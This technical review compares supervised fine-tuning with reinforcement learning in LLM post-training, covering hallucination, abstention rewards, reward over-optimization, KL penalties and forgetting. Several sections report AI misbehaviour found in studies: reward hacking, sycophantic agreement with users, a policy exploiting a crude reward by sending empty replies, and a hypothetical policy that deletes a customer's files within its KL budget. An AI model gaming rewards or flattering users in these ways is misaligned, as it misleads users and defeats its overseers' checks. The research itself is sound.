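The papers that introduced these methods reported better results than the two-stage order, but Limozin and colleagues found that many had used faulty SFT in the comparison. To save memory, training software splits each batch into parts and adds up their gradients. A bug in DeepSpeed, a widely used library, passed on only the first part's gradient when the optimizer ran on the computer's main processor. A second bug, in other software, gave every part of a batch equal weight regardless of length, so a token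 in a part with 100 answer tokens counted ten times as much as one in a part with 1,000. Fixing both bugs raised an SFT model's average on six tests from 48.3 to 54.0, with nearly all of the gain coming from the first fix. The mixed methods ran on different software, so the DeepSpeed bug weakened only the two-stage models they were compared with. SRFT's baseline was weak because its learning rate was a tenth of what the others used.

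With SFT corrected, the averages are as follows.

| Model and tests | SFT only | SFT, then reinforcement | Best single-stage method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math 7B, mathematics | 52.2 | 57.0 | 53.2 |
| Qwen2.5-Math 7B, science and general knowledge | 52.4 | 59.9 | 62.5 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, mathematics | 33.9 | 43.7 | 21.5 |

On Llama, SFT alone beat every single-stage method by at least 12 points. These methods had to teach the model mathematics and refine its answers at the same time, and most of its own answers earned no reward. With a higher learning rate and only 50 steps of reinforcement learning, the two-stage order also used about half as much computation as LUFFY, and the Qwen model still averaged 55.6 in mathematics.

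SRFT remained ahead outside mathematics, so mixing may help somewhat with generalization. Its scores come from its own paper, as do those of Prefix-RFT and HPT, which also used a simpler prompt on Llama. The comparison also leaves out reinforcement learning on the raw pretrained models. Limozin and colleagues point out that a mixed method might still help if it started from a properly trained SFT model, which none of the papers had tested. Even so, their result removes most of the published evidence for replacing the two stages with one.

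### How the 2026 recipe differs

Models in current technical reports are still trained in the same order of stages as in 2022, but the contents of the stages have changed. *Sage-A1.5* (October 2026), a report on a model for long tasks and scientific work, describes two stages. The first is SFT on recorded tasks instead of single answers. The recordings come from several *harnesses* (programs that give a model tools and carry out its commands), including Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex. The developers filter the recordings with checks suited to each field and convert the tool calls to a common format. Some of the examples mainly teach the model how to work within a harness.

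The second stage trains the student on its own attempts, combining reinforcement learning on task outcomes with on-policy distillation from several teachers. Checking the outcome can show that a task succeeded, but not that every step was sound. A teacher scores each token, though its scores may be wrong. For some tasks, such as following instructions, the student can learn from both signals. In some fields, the student gains most of its expertise from the teachers during this stage, so SFT serves mainly to make its attempts good enough for a teacher to correct.

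Other developers keep the two signals separate. *Large Language Model Post-Training* describes an increasingly common sequence of supervised fine-tuning, then reinforcement learning, then distillation, which DeepSeek-V4 and the other merged models of 2026 follow.

InstructGPT's reinforcement stage used a model of people's preferences to give each whole answer a single score. In Sage-A1.5, much of the feedback comes from automatic checks and other models. Its second stage also mixes imitation with reinforcement, but unlike in most single-stage methods, the student has already been through SFT, and the teachers judge what the student wrote instead of supplying their own solutions.

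## What imitation alone teaches a chatbot badly

A person writing a demonstration can draw on memory, a search engine or a colleague, but the model trained to copy it has only the prompt and what it learned in pretraining. In a 2023 talk at Berkeley, John Schulman, a co-founder of OpenAI, argued that this mismatch makes SFT a cause of *hallucinations*, which are plausible but false statements. Yoav Goldberg wrote up and extended the argument in *Reinforcement Learning for Language Models* (2023).

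### Copying an answer without the knowledge behind it

The argument applies to questions that a model has to answer from memory. Suppose a prompt asks for the birthday of an obscure chemist, and the labeler looks it up and writes "12 May". If the model already stored that date in pretraining, the example teaches it to recall stored information. If not, the model may memorize this one date, which has little effect, or it may learn to answer any birthday question with a specific date, whether or not it has one stored. Developers want SFT to teach general patterns, so Goldberg concludes that it "teaches the model to lie".

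Demonstrations of "I don't know" have the opposite problem, because they reflect gaps in the labeler's knowledge.

| | Labeler writes the answer | Labeler writes "I don't know" |
|---|---|---|
| Model has the fact | Learns to recall it | Learns to withhold it |
| Model lacks the fact | Learns to make one up | Learns to abstain |

The labeler cannot see which row applies.

Under log loss, a model does best by guessing when it doesn't know the answer. If labelers always answer birthday questions with a date and the model doesn't know which one, spreading its probability evenly over 365 days gives a loss of 5.9 nats per example. Putting any probability on "I don't know" raises the loss, because the labelers never write it.

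In reinforcement learning, the model writes its own answer. Made-up answers are usually wrong and score badly, so Goldberg expects the model to learn to answer from its stored knowledge or abstain. But a model that never writes "I don't know" can't earn a reward for it, so he suggests teaching the phrase with some supervised fine-tuning first.

One reader of Goldberg's post objected that in OpenAI's InstructGPT paper, SFT models made things up less often than both GPT-3 and the models trained with reinforcement learning. That measurement covered tasks such as summarization, where the prompt contains the facts, so it doesn't test Goldberg's argument. Another reader asked why training that updates all the weights wouldn't add new facts to the model, as pretraining does.

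### Fine-tuning on facts the model lacks

Gekhman, Yona and colleagues (2024) answered this question with an experiment on Google's PaLM 2-S in *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?*. To find out which facts the pretrained model had learned, they used ten different prompts to collect 170 answers to each of thousands of short questions, such as "Where is Benedict located?" They classed a fact as unknown if none of the answers was correct, which was the case for 36 percent of the questions. They then fine-tuned the model on datasets of equal size with different shares of unknown facts, and tested it on questions outside the training data.

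The model learned unknown facts much more slowly than known ones. When accuracy on held-out questions peaked, after 5 to 10 passes over the data, it had learned most of the known examples and few of the unknown ones. Removing the unknown examples barely changed the results up to that point, but they did harm with longer training, as these figures for datasets with a single kind of example show.

| Facts in the training data | Accuracy on well-known facts, at the peak | After 50 passes | Accuracy on all test questions, at the peak | After 50 passes |
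|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always recalled | 98.7% | 98.4% | 40.5% | 40.0% |
| Sometimes recalled | 98.4% | 97.5% | 43.6% | 43.2% |
| Unknown | 95.6% | 55.8% | 37.5% | 25.8% |

A linear fit across all the mixed datasets summarizes the pattern:

$$\text{accuracy}\approx 36.9+7.3\,k-8.3\,u$$

Here *k* and *u* are the shares of the dataset that are known and unknown examples the model has learned. The coefficients were smaller (3.2 and −3.0) on seven types of question that never appeared in training, but the pattern was the same. Learning new facts about where places are can therefore lower accuracy on questions about who founded a company.

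Fine-tuning can teach a model new facts, but it does so slowly, and the model gets worse at recalling facts it already knew. It is less clear whether fine-tuning also teaches the model to make things up. Gekhman and colleagues think it does, but they measured accuracy, which would also fall if learning new facts had damaged the model's knowledge of old ones. *Understanding New-Knowledge-Induced Factual Hallucinations in LLMs* (2025) cites a result by Sun and colleagues that fits the explanation that old knowledge was damaged. After a model learned a new fact, the name in the answer became more probable even in unrelated contexts.

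Other work also supports fine-tuning models on what they already know. Gekhman and colleagues report that Ghosal and colleagues found models fine-tuned on well-known facts to be more accurate than models fine-tuned on obscure ones. Ren and colleagues got matching results with multiple-choice questions. For Llama 3, Meta chose fine-tuning examples that agreed with what the model had learned in pretraining.

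Gekhman and colleagues also tried relabeling every unknown example as "I don't know" in a dataset where half the facts were unknown. At its peak, the resulting model answered 58.7 percent of the test questions and got 61.8 percent of those right, while the ordinary model answered every question and got 43.0 percent right. Across all questions, wrong answers fell from 57 to 22 percent, but correct answers also fell, from 43 to 36 percent. The model therefore declined some questions it could have answered correctly, even though its labels came from a test of its own knowledge.

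### The default guess

Kang, Wallace and colleagues (2024) test the guessing explanation more directly in *Unfamiliar Finetuning Examples Control How Language Models Hallucinate*. They propose that a model can't connect unfamiliar questions to their answers, so it learns a single blind guess that fits those examples best on average. It then makes the same guess whenever a new question is unfamiliar.

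Researchers fine-tuned two copies of Llama 2 7B on different sets of multiple-choice questions with options A to D. In the first set, the correct answers were spread evenly over the four letters. In the second, the correct answers to unfamiliar questions were split evenly between B and C. Both models favored the correct letter on familiar test questions. As the questions became less familiar, each model's predictions approached a default set by the unfamiliar examples in its training data, which was an even spread over the four letters for the first model and half B and half C for the second.

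A further experiment varied which questions in a trivia dataset were answered "I don't know." One model was trained with that answer on unfamiliar questions, and another was trained with it equally often but on randomly chosen questions. The first model abstained more as questions became less familiar, while the second abstained at about the same rate regardless of familiarity. An "I don't know" label is useful only if it matches a gap in the model's own knowledge, and labelers who report only what they themselves don't know cannot ensure that.

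### Treating one's own guess as evidence

The mismatch causes further trouble when a model builds on its guess. *Shaking the foundations* (Ortega, Kunesch et al., 2021) illustrates this with two boxes, one containing a prize and the other a frog. An expert who knows where the prize is always opens the right box. A model trained on recordings of the expert correctly learns that each box is opened half the time and that the opened box always contains the prize. When the model has to choose, it picks a box at random. It then predicts a prize with certainty, when the true chance is one half, because nobody in its data opened the wrong box.

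Ortega and colleagues call this *self-delusion*. Let θ be the hidden fact, *a* the action and *o* the result. The probability of θ should depend on who chose the action:

$$\text{expert chose: }\;P(\theta\mid a,o)\propto P(\theta)\,P(a\mid\theta)\,P(o\mid\theta,a)$$

$$\text{model chose: }\;P(\theta\mid \mathrm{do}(a),o)\propto P(\theta)\,P(o\mid\theta,a)$$

When an expert who knows θ chooses an action, that action is evidence about θ, so the first formula includes $P(a\mid\theta)$. The "do" in the second formula marks an action chosen without knowing θ, which provides no evidence about it. A model that only predicts the expert uses the first formula for its own actions too, so it treats them as evidence about θ.

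In a second example, a slot machine has five arms. The best arm pays out 75 percent of the time, and each of the others pays out 25 percent of the time. The expert pulls the best arm 60 percent of the time and each of the others 10 percent. Suppose the model, which doesn't know which arm is best, pulls arm 3 and gets nothing. The probability that arm 3 is the best should fall from 20 to 8 percent. But if the model treats its own pull as if the expert had made it, the probability rises to 33 percent, and every further loss on arm 3 doubles the odds again. In three simulated runs of 20 pulls, a model that made this mistake settled on a wrong arm twice. In one of those runs, it pulled arm 3 nineteen times and won five times. Models that did not treat their own pulls as evidence found the best arm in all three runs.

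Something similar can happen in text. People who give a specific date have usually checked it, so once a model has guessed a date, it is most likely to continue as if the date were correct.

Unlike exposure bias, self-delusion does not shrink as the learner's predictions approach the expert's. The model with the boxes predicts the expert perfectly and still draws the wrong conclusion, so more data or a larger model would not help. Ortega and colleagues propose a remedy similar to DAgger: an expert who knows θ labels the situations that the learner's own actions create. They say it is an open problem how a model could learn to avoid self-delusion from recordings alone, at least without assumptions about what the expert knew. They expect the effect to be negligible when a conversation soon reveals the missing information, and they tested it numerically only on the slot machine, so its size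 in chatbots is unclear.

### Copying a stronger model's style

When the demonstrator is a stronger model, the student lacks some of the teacher's knowledge. In early 2023, several groups fine-tuned small open models on ChatGPT's answers and reported that the resulting models were nearly as good as ChatGPT. In *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs*, Gudibande, Wallace and colleagues (2023) examined this claim using models with up to 13 billion parameters and up to 150 million tokens of training data, mostly conversations that people had posted online.

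Crowd workers rated about 70 percent of the best imitation model's answers as equal to or better than ChatGPT's. The imitation models had learned ChatGPT's style. When ChatGPT answered with a list, the original model also used one 13 percent of the time, while the imitation model did so up to 81 percent of the time. The share of answers in an authoritative tone rose from 57 to 98 percent. In one example, the imitation model was asked how one reinforcement learning algorithm improves on another. Its reply followed the same structure as ChatGPT's, with an overview, a list and a summary, but the content was completely wrong.

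Accuracy on Natural Questions, a test of factual knowledge, showed what the crowd workers had missed.

| Training data | 7B model | 13B model |
|---|---|---|
| None | 17 | 20 |
| Broad conversations with ChatGPT | 10 | 15 |
| 6,000 short factual questions answered by ChatGPT | 22 | 27 |

ChatGPT itself scored 31. The 6,000 factual examples are unlikely to contain many of the tested facts, so they probably helped mostly by teaching the models to recall facts they already had. Adding more conversations did not help, but starting from a larger pretrained model did.

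Later distillation has worked better than this result might suggest, as Thinking Machines Lab's mathematics results showed. Training on a teacher's worked solutions is closer to the narrow imitation that worked for Gudibande and colleagues, though on a much larger scale and with a stronger student. The student can also reuse the steps in a written solution on new problems, while learning a fact such as one person's birthday doesn't help it work out another's.

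On-policy distillation doesn't remove the mismatch in knowledge either. A teacher that has learned a fact would not write "I don't know", so its scores don't train the student to abstain when only the student lacks that fact. Goldberg also warned of the reverse case, where the student copies the teacher's refusals on questions the student could have answered.

### Rewards that make abstaining worthwhile

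A reward can depend on whether the model's own answer is right, so nobody has to know in advance what the model has stored. Suppose a correct answer earns 1, a wrong one costs *c* and abstaining earns 0. If the model's answer is correct with probability *p*, answering is worth more than abstaining when

$$p-c\,(1-p)>0,\qquad\text{that is,}\qquad p>\frac{c}{1+c}$$

With *c* = 3, answering pays only above 75 percent confidence.

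| Chance of being right | Value of answering if errors cost 0 | If errors cost 1 | If errors cost 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 0.30 | −0.40 | −1.80 |
| 60% | 0.60 | 0.20 | −0.60 |
| 75% | 0.75 | 0.50 | 0 |
| 90% | 0.90 | 0.80 | 0.60 |

Kang and colleagues tested this type of reward with PPO. A correct answer scored 2 and a wrong one scored −3. Abstaining scored −3 in one version and 0 in the other. A random guess among four options scores −1.75 on average, which is better than abstaining in the first version but worse in the second. As questions became less familiar, the first model increasingly guessed and the second increasingly abstained.

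Long answers need a score for each fact. For short biographies and plot summaries, Kang and colleagues gave 2 points for every true fact and subtracted 3 for every false one, so a fact was worth including only above 60 percent confidence. Automatic fact-checking was too slow to use during reinforcement learning, so they trained a reward model to predict the scores. The same mismatch reappeared in the reward model. When they trained it on answers by GPT-3.5, which contained true facts the reward model could not check, it learned to give unfamiliar claims high scores. A second reward model, trained on answers by the same pretrained model it was built on, learned to give unfamiliar claims low scores because those answers were mostly wrong on unfamiliar subjects.

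| Training | True facts in biographies | True facts in plot summaries |
|---|---|---|
| SFT | 47% | 45% |
| Reinforcement, reward model trained on GPT-3.5's answers | 53% | 54% |
| Reinforcement, reward model trained on its own base model's answers | 64% | 80% |

When asked about *Sam and Friends*, an early puppet show, the SFT model described a yellow dog who lives with a boy named Jimmy. The model trained with the second reward model wrote only that it was a series of short films with puppets. That answer is still wrong about the short films, but it contains fewer false claims.

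### When the grader rewards guessing

These experiments set a penalty for errors, but chatbot training often does not. In RLHF, the penalty depends on which answers people prefer. Suppose raters can check answers, and prefer a correct answer to "I don't know" and "I don't know" to a wrong answer. If a reward model can't tell which answers are correct, it learns only how often they beat "I don't know". Answers that are right 60 percent of the time win 60 percent of these comparisons, so they get a higher reward than abstaining. The same is true of any answers that are right more than 50 percent of the time, however harmful an error would be. The Decoder reports a similar concern from Schulman, that rankings don't show how much better or more correct one answer is than another.

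Raters also miss errors. If they accept a fifth of wrong answers as correct, the threshold drops to 37.5 percent. *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) argues that raters often prefer confident answers to hedged ones, so both RLHF and DPO reward plausible fabrications.

In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) examined ten popular benchmarks and found that nine mark each answer simply as right or wrong and give no credit for "I don't know". The tenth gives partial credit, but its scale may still rate abstaining below an answer with errors. Under right-or-wrong marking, a model that guesses whenever it is unsure scores higher than an equally knowledgeable model that abstains, so developers who tune their models to these tests select for guessing. Reinforcement learning on checkable problems creates the same incentive if the reward is 1 for a right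 answer and 0 for anything else.

SFT on facts the model lacks can add to hallucination, but Kalai and colleagues also trace part of the problem to pretraining. If 20 percent of the birthdays in the pretraining text appear exactly once, their theory predicts that the pretrained model will get at least 20 percent of birthdays wrong.

They propose stating the threshold *t* in each test question and deducting *t*/(1 − *t*) points for an error. This is the rule above with *c* written in terms of *t*. They want the established benchmarks to adopt it, because a few specialized hallucination tests would not outweigh all the other benchmarks.

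At least one major index now counts wrong answers separately from abstentions. The testing firm Artificial Analysis asks models 3,000 factual questions and measures a "hallucination rate", which is the share of a model's incorrect answers and abstentions that are incorrect answers. According to Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology*, accuracy on these questions counts for 10 percent of its overall index and avoiding hallucination for 5 percent. With these weights, a model that gets 60 percent right and abstains on half of the rest would raise its score by guessing on another question only if the guess had at least a 77 percent chance of being correct.

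On Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience* leaderboard, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 at maximum effort has the highest accuracy, 79 percent, but Google's Gemini 4 Carbon at medium effort guesses least, with the lowest hallucination rate. This rate is the share of wrong answers among the questions a model doesn't get right, so a model that gets 80 percent of questions right and has a rate of 50 percent is wrong on 10 percent of all questions.

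A model's readiness to abstain can also change without a loss of accuracy. Artificial Analysis (2026) found that the rate fell from 92 percent for GPT-5.6 Sol to 51 percent for GPT-6 Astra, with no drop in accuracy. But the tests covered only finished models, so the results do not show whether SFT, reinforcement learning or something else OpenAI changed caused the difference.

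## What reward optimization damages, and how imitation limits it

Developers fit a reward model to a limited number of comparisons, so it gives some bad answers high scores. A policy trained to earn high scores will eventually produce those answers. The learned reward then keeps rising while the true quality of the answers falls, which researchers call *over-optimization* or reward hacking. The usual defenses keep the policy's output close to text it has learned, or could learn, by imitation.

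### The rise and fall of true quality

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, measured the effect using a "gold" reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of human labelers. The gold model labeled 100,000 pairs of answers, and the researchers trained smaller "proxy" reward models on its labels. They then optimized a policy against each proxy and scored the results with the gold model.

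Let *d* be the square root of the reverse KL from the optimized policy to the initial one. The gold score followed these curves:

$$R_{\text{best-of-}n}(d)=d\,(\alpha-\beta d)\qquad R_{\text{RL}}(d)=d\,(\alpha-\beta\ln d)$$

Here α and β are fitted constants, and β is unrelated to the KL penalty. Both curves rise, peak and fall. By these formulas, best-of-*n* selection loses its entire gain when the KL reaches four times its value at the peak, and reinforcement learning does so at about 7.4 times. The researchers chose the first formula using selections from up to 1,000 answers, then confirmed it with up to 60,000.

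Random error in the proxy explains only part of this. Suppose a proxy score is the true quality plus independent noise, both normally distributed with the same variance. An answer that scores 2 points above average is then, on average, only 1 point better in true quality. True quality would still rise with the proxy score, at half the rate, so the measured decline means that the proxies' errors were more harmful than independent noise.

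Overoptimization also occurs in methods that skip the reward model. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that the formula that describes it in reinforcement learning also fits DPO and similar methods, with quality measured by GPT-4's judgments.

Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, repeated the measurement with a gold model of 70 billion parameters and proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion. They varied the number of comparisons *M* from 600 to 300,000. Their theory predicts that the best achievable gain grows roughly as

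$$\sqrt{\min\{\ln M,\;K\}}$$

where *K* is the KL the policy may spend. The measured peaks fit the square root of ln *M* closely, although for the smallest proxy ln *M* itself fit about as well. Either way, data helps slowly. Going from 600 to 300,000 comparisons raises the square root of ln *M* by only 40 percent. The theory also implies that ten times as many comparisons justify only about 2.3 nats more KL. These experiments selected or reweighted answers from a fixed model, so the law still needs a test on policies trained by reinforcement learning.

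### Flattery and lost variety

A reward model can also be wrong because the people it learned from preferred the wrong answers. In 2023, Sharma and colleagues tested the reward model used for Anthropic's Claude 2 on users' misconceptions. It scored an answer that agreed with the user above a plain correction 95 percent of the time. For the hardest misconceptions, it scored the agreeing answer above a fuller, more helpful correction 45 percent of the time. In April 2025, OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o that had made the model excessively agreeable. The company said that a new reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings had weakened the signal that limited flattery.

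Optimizing a reward reduces variety even when the reward is accurate. Without a penalty, the policy that maximizes reward always gives the highest-scoring answer, even when many others are nearly as good. Kirk and colleagues reported in 2023 that models trained with RLHF handled unfamiliar inputs better than models trained with SFT, but gave much less varied answers to the same prompt.

Changes in reinforcement learning's own samples over time seem to contribute to the damage. *Endogenous Forgetting in RL Post-Training* (2026) used the successful answers from reinforcement learning runs for SFT, either in their original order or shuffled. Models trained in the original order solved more new problems at some point in training, but also went on to fail more of the problems they had already solved. In all six settings, they ended with a lower pass@64 than models trained on the shuffled answers.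 Both groups trained on the same answers, so the difference came from the order.

### Three ways to hold the policy back

The most common safeguard is RLHF's KL penalty, which discourages the model from moving far from the SFT model. *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* (2022) interprets the penalized optimum as a Bayesian update, with the SFT model as the prior and the reward as the evidence. The optimum therefore keeps some probability on a good answer that the SFT model often writes, even if another answer scores higher, which preserves some variety.

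In Gao and colleagues' experiments on over-optimization, the KL penalty let the policy earn more proxy reward at a given KL, but no more gold reward. Its effect was much like that of stopping training early. They warn that this result may depend on their settings. The penalty is still useful when developers cannot measure true quality often enough to know when to stop.

InstructGPT added a second safeguard, called PPO-ptx, which mixes pretraining text into the updates. The full objective is

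$$\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\!\left[r(x,y)-\beta\ln\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{SFT}}(y\mid x)}\right]+\gamma\,\mathbb{E}_{z\sim\text{pretraining}}\big[\ln\pi(z)\big]$$

The last term is ordinary next-token prediction on pretraining text. Ouyang and colleagues set its weight, γ, to 27.8 and the weight of the KL penalty, β, to 0.02. Without the last term, reinforcement learning had made the model worse than GPT-3 at reading comprehension, translation and some other public tests. Adding it reduced these declines on every test, though the model still trailed GPT-3 on some, and labelers liked the model's answers just as much. Raising β a hundredfold instead did not fully reverse the declines, probably because the KL penalty applies only to the prompts used in reinforcement learning, which cover far less than pretraining text does.

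The third safeguard adds an SFT term to DPO:

$$\mathcal{L}=\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}}-\lambda\ln\pi(y_w\mid x)$$

The extra term keeps the preferred answer probable, which DPO alone does not ensure. In the earlier example, DPO favored a policy that almost always wrote the unjudged answer C over one that wrote the preferred answer A 90 percent of the time. With the extra term at λ = 0.1, the first policy has a loss of 0.47 and the second has a lower loss of 0.12. In 2024, Pang and colleagues trained a 70-billion-parameter Llama 2 model on pairs of its own right and wrong solutions to school mathematics problems. It solved 61.8 percent of test problems after DPO alone and 73.1 percent with the extra term. Also in 2024, Liu and colleagues proposed a version of the term to counter over-optimization. According to *Supervised Fine-Tuning versus Reinforcement Learning*, they applied the SFT loss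 to samples from the base model.

### What a small KL distance still allows

A KL penalty keeps the policy close to an imitator, but the policy can still be far from the people imitated. *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* (Cohen, Bengio and colleagues, 2024) shows how large the difference can be. Suppose a demonstrator never deletes a customer's files, but an imitator gives this action a probability of 0.5 percent because its training data can't rule the action out. The imitator is very accurate, with a forward KL from the demonstrator of 0.005 nats. Yet a policy that always deletes the files has a reverse KL of just 5.3 nats to the imitator, while its reverse KL to the demonstrator is infinite.

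Their main theorem concerns an ideal imitator that considers every computable explanation of the demonstrator's behavior and gives shorter programs more weight. The argument goes as follows:

1. Take any program that predicts the demonstrator well. Add the instruction "once event *E* has happened, do whatever earns the most reward".
2. If *E* has never happened, both programs have made identical predictions, so no data can favor the original.
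3. If the added instruction is Δ bits long, the imitator must give the altered program at least $2^{-\Delta}$ times the weight of the original.
4. When *E* happens, a reward-seeking policy can behave like the altered program. The switch costs at most about 0.69 × Δ nats.

A 200-bit instruction adds at most 139 nats to the policy's total KL divergence, however long the policy then runs. Over a million tokens, that averages 0.00014 nats per token. More demonstrations help only by reducing the number of simple events that have never happened, and the paper proves that this number falls extremely slowly. Replacing KL divergence with total variation distance would make things worse, since the policy could then take actions that even a perfect imitator would never take.

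No real system is such an imitator, so Cohen and colleagues also ran an experiment with Mixtral 8x7B, a pretrained language model. The policy played a teacher in a written conversation, and Mixtral played the student. Another model scored each student reply from 0 to 1 by how positive it sounded, with an empty reply scored as neutral, at 0.5. The policy had a total KL budget of 10 or 20 nats relative to Mixtral for a 256-token conversation.

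The teacher learned to send empty replies, and the student sent empty replies back. Nearly all the KL divergence from Mixtral came in the first few turns, because once a transcript contains several empty replies, Mixtral predicts more of them. When allowed 20 nats of divergence, the teacher also switched from double to single line spacing, which fit more replies into the conversation. When GPT-3.5 compared transcripts, it judged plain Mixtral the better teacher in 85 percent of comparisons with the 10-nat policy and 89 percent with the 20-nat policy.

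A KL budget of 10 nats is enough for a fine-tuned model to always do something that the reference model does in only one of 22,000 conversations. The researchers doubt that even one real teacher in 22,000 would repeatedly answer a student's remarks with silence. The reward was crude, and a company would probably have noticed the problem. But the limit on KL was stricter than the usual penalty, and the model still behaved unlike any demonstrator. The result also shows why total KL matters more than the average per token, since averaging over a long episode can make a large change look small.

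### Evidence that reinforcement learning preserves more

So far, imitation has been the safeguard and reinforcement learning the danger. Two papers from 2025 support nearly the opposite view.

Chu, Zhai and colleagues (2025), in *SFT Memorizes, RL Generalizes*, trained an 11-billion-parameter Llama model on two tasks and then tested it under different rules. One task was a card game in which the model combines four numbers to make 24. Jacks, queens and kings all counted as 10 in training, but as 11, 12 and 13 in the test. The other was navigating city streets, with compass directions in training and "left" and "right" in the test. Both tasks had a text version and an image version.

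| Test with changed rules | Before | After reinforcement learning | After SFT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cards, text | 11.5% | 15.0% | 3.4% |
| Cards, images | 11.2% | 14.2% | 5.6% |
| Navigation, text | 80.8% | 91.8% | 1.3% |
| Navigation, images | 35.7% | 45.0% | 2.5% |

The navigation figures measure correct steps, not completed routes. The researchers began reinforcement learning with a model that had already received some SFT, which they found necessary to stabilize its output format.

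Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025), in *RL's Razor*, studied *forgetting*, the loss of old abilities while a model learns a new task. They trained a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model on mathematics, chemistry questions and tool use, trying dozens of settings each for reinforcement learning and SFT. As accuracy on the new task rose, reinforcement learning left scores on unrelated tests almost unchanged, while SFT reached similar accuracy only when those scores fell. A robot model showed the same pattern.

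The best predictor of forgetting was the forward KL divergence from the original model to the trained one, measured on the new task. It explained 96 percent of the variation in a small image-recognition experiment and 71 percent in the language models. Reinforcement learning tends to keep this divergence small even without a KL penalty, because it only reweights answers the model already gives.

For example, suppose a task accepts any even digit, and the model answers "2" with probability 0.3, "4" with probability 0.1, and an odd digit otherwise. Keeping only the correct answers gives a distribution with 0.75 on "2" and 0.25 on "4". Its reverse KL from the original model is 0.92 nats, the smallest possible for a distribution that is always correct. If every demonstration is "4", SFT reaches the same accuracy but moves the model 2.30 nats away.

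Shenfeld and colleagues also tested whether learning from failures explains the difference in forgetting. A version of reinforcement learning that trained only on the model's correct answers caused about as little forgetting as the full method. An offline preference method that used wrong answers from another model caused about as much forgetting as SFT. Forgetting therefore depended on whose answers the model trained on.

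A model's distance from its starting point does not fully explain how much it forgets. In a small experiment, *Post-Training is About States, Not Tokens* (2026) compared SFT with on-policy distillation from a deliberately damaging teacher. Both moved the model's outputs by almost the same amount on another measure of distance, but the model retained 83 percent of its earlier performance after SFT and 95 percent after distillation. *Mechanistic origins of catastrophic forgetting* (2026) found that reinforcement learning disrupted fewer of a model's internal circuits than SFT, but the model learned the new task more slowly.

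### How much of the gap comes from the data

*RL's Razor* contains evidence that SFT need not cause more forgetting than reinforcement learning. In the image experiment, the researchers could calculate the correct labels closest to the original model's predictions. SFT on those labels caused less forgetting than reinforcement learning. SFT on answers from a model trained by reinforcement learning matched that model's balance of learning and forgetting.

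*Debunk the Myth of SFT Generalization* (Lin, Sang and colleagues, 2025) traces the failure on changed rules to training prompts that never varied. The researchers used the same card game and Sokoban, a puzzle about pushing boxes. A model trained on "up", "down", "left" and "right" kept using those words when the prompt asked for numbers. When the researchers scored its answers by the old rules, it did about as well as before, so it could still play but ignored the new instructions. Replacing the four words with random ones in each training example largely fixed this. Harder puzzles also required demonstrations with written reasoning, which came from a model already trained on the task with reinforcement learning.

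Hou, Zhang and colleagues (2026) point out in *Rethinking "RL Generalizes, SFT Memorizes"* that comparisons with reinforcement learning often give SFT far less data. In their setup, reinforcement learning used eight attempts at each mathematics problem and SFT used one correct solution. Reinforcement learning raised a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model's average on twelve tests outside mathematics from 33.8 to 43.8, and SFT initially did worse. SFT caught up when it was given about 138,000 attempts, as many as reinforcement learning had used. About 98,000 of these attempts had wrong final answers, but including them helped, perhaps because many of their steps were correct. The larger datasets also covered more of the rarer ways of solving a problem.

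The best mixture beat reinforcement learning, but 90 percent of it came from a model that had already been trained with reinforcement learning. These results suggest that SFT can pass on what a model learns through reinforcement learning, but they don't show that SFT can replace reinforcement learning.

Forgetting may also come from training too aggressively. *SFT-as-Context Mitigates Forgetting in Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2026) reports that SFT cut general abilities by 33.2 percentage points on average. *Retaining by Doing* (2025) found that a lower learning rate reduced forgetting but never reached the same score on the new task. In *Tune for Retention, Not Just Gain*, Joshi, Srebro and Malach (2026) also reduced the batch size and got a different result. On a tool-use task, the gentler settings lowered new-task accuracy by 1.03 points, or one of the 97 test examples, and preserved 9.27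 points more of the old abilities. When they repeated the case in which *Retaining by Doing* had found the most forgetting, gentler SFT matched reinforcement learning on the new task with essentially no loss elsewhere.

Other remedies change the weight of each token in the loss. *Entropy-Adaptive Fine-Tuning* (2026) looked for tokens where the model was confident of one continuation and the demonstration had another. Such conflicts are common in SFT data but rare in the model's own text, and leaving them out of the loss nearly eliminated forgetting. Dynamic fine-tuning also gives less weight to tokens the model finds improbable. Wu and colleagues found that SFT lowered a 7-billion-parameter model's score on the AIME 2024 mathematics competition from 6.7 to 2.5 percent, while dynamic fine-tuning raised it to 8.6 percent. Both remedies can weaken or remove useful corrections, since a confident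 model may be wrong.

Forgetting also depends on the match between teacher and student. In *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* (2026), demonstrations from a Qwen model caused much broader forgetting in a Gemma student than in a Qwen student. The Qwen student also scored higher than the models trained by reinforcement learning on a test of graduate-level science.

Much of the forgetting in SFT comes from aggressive training settings and from demonstrations very different from the model's own writing. Together, the replies make it hard to argue that the SFT loss itself is the cause. Reinforcement learning still has a practical advantage, because it generates suitable data automatically.

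### Is imitation the safer method?

The safety argument for imitation is that it doesn't search for high scores. SFT doesn't train a model to exploit errors in a reward model, and a perfect copy of a careful person would be as safe as that person. The evidence on forgetting concerns a different harm, so it doesn't refute this argument. Chu et al. and Shenfeld et al. both rewarded answers that a program could check, so their policies had no learned reward to exploit. Their results show that reinforcement learning can preserve old abilities, but they don't establish that it is safe with a flawed reward.

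But SFT can also do harm. The old abilities that Joshi and colleagues tested included refusing harmful requests and resisting attempts to bypass those refusals, so a model that forgets them may become less safe even if every new demonstration is harmless. A model that copies an expert imperfectly also has to extrapolate what the expert would do in situations the demonstrations didn't cover.

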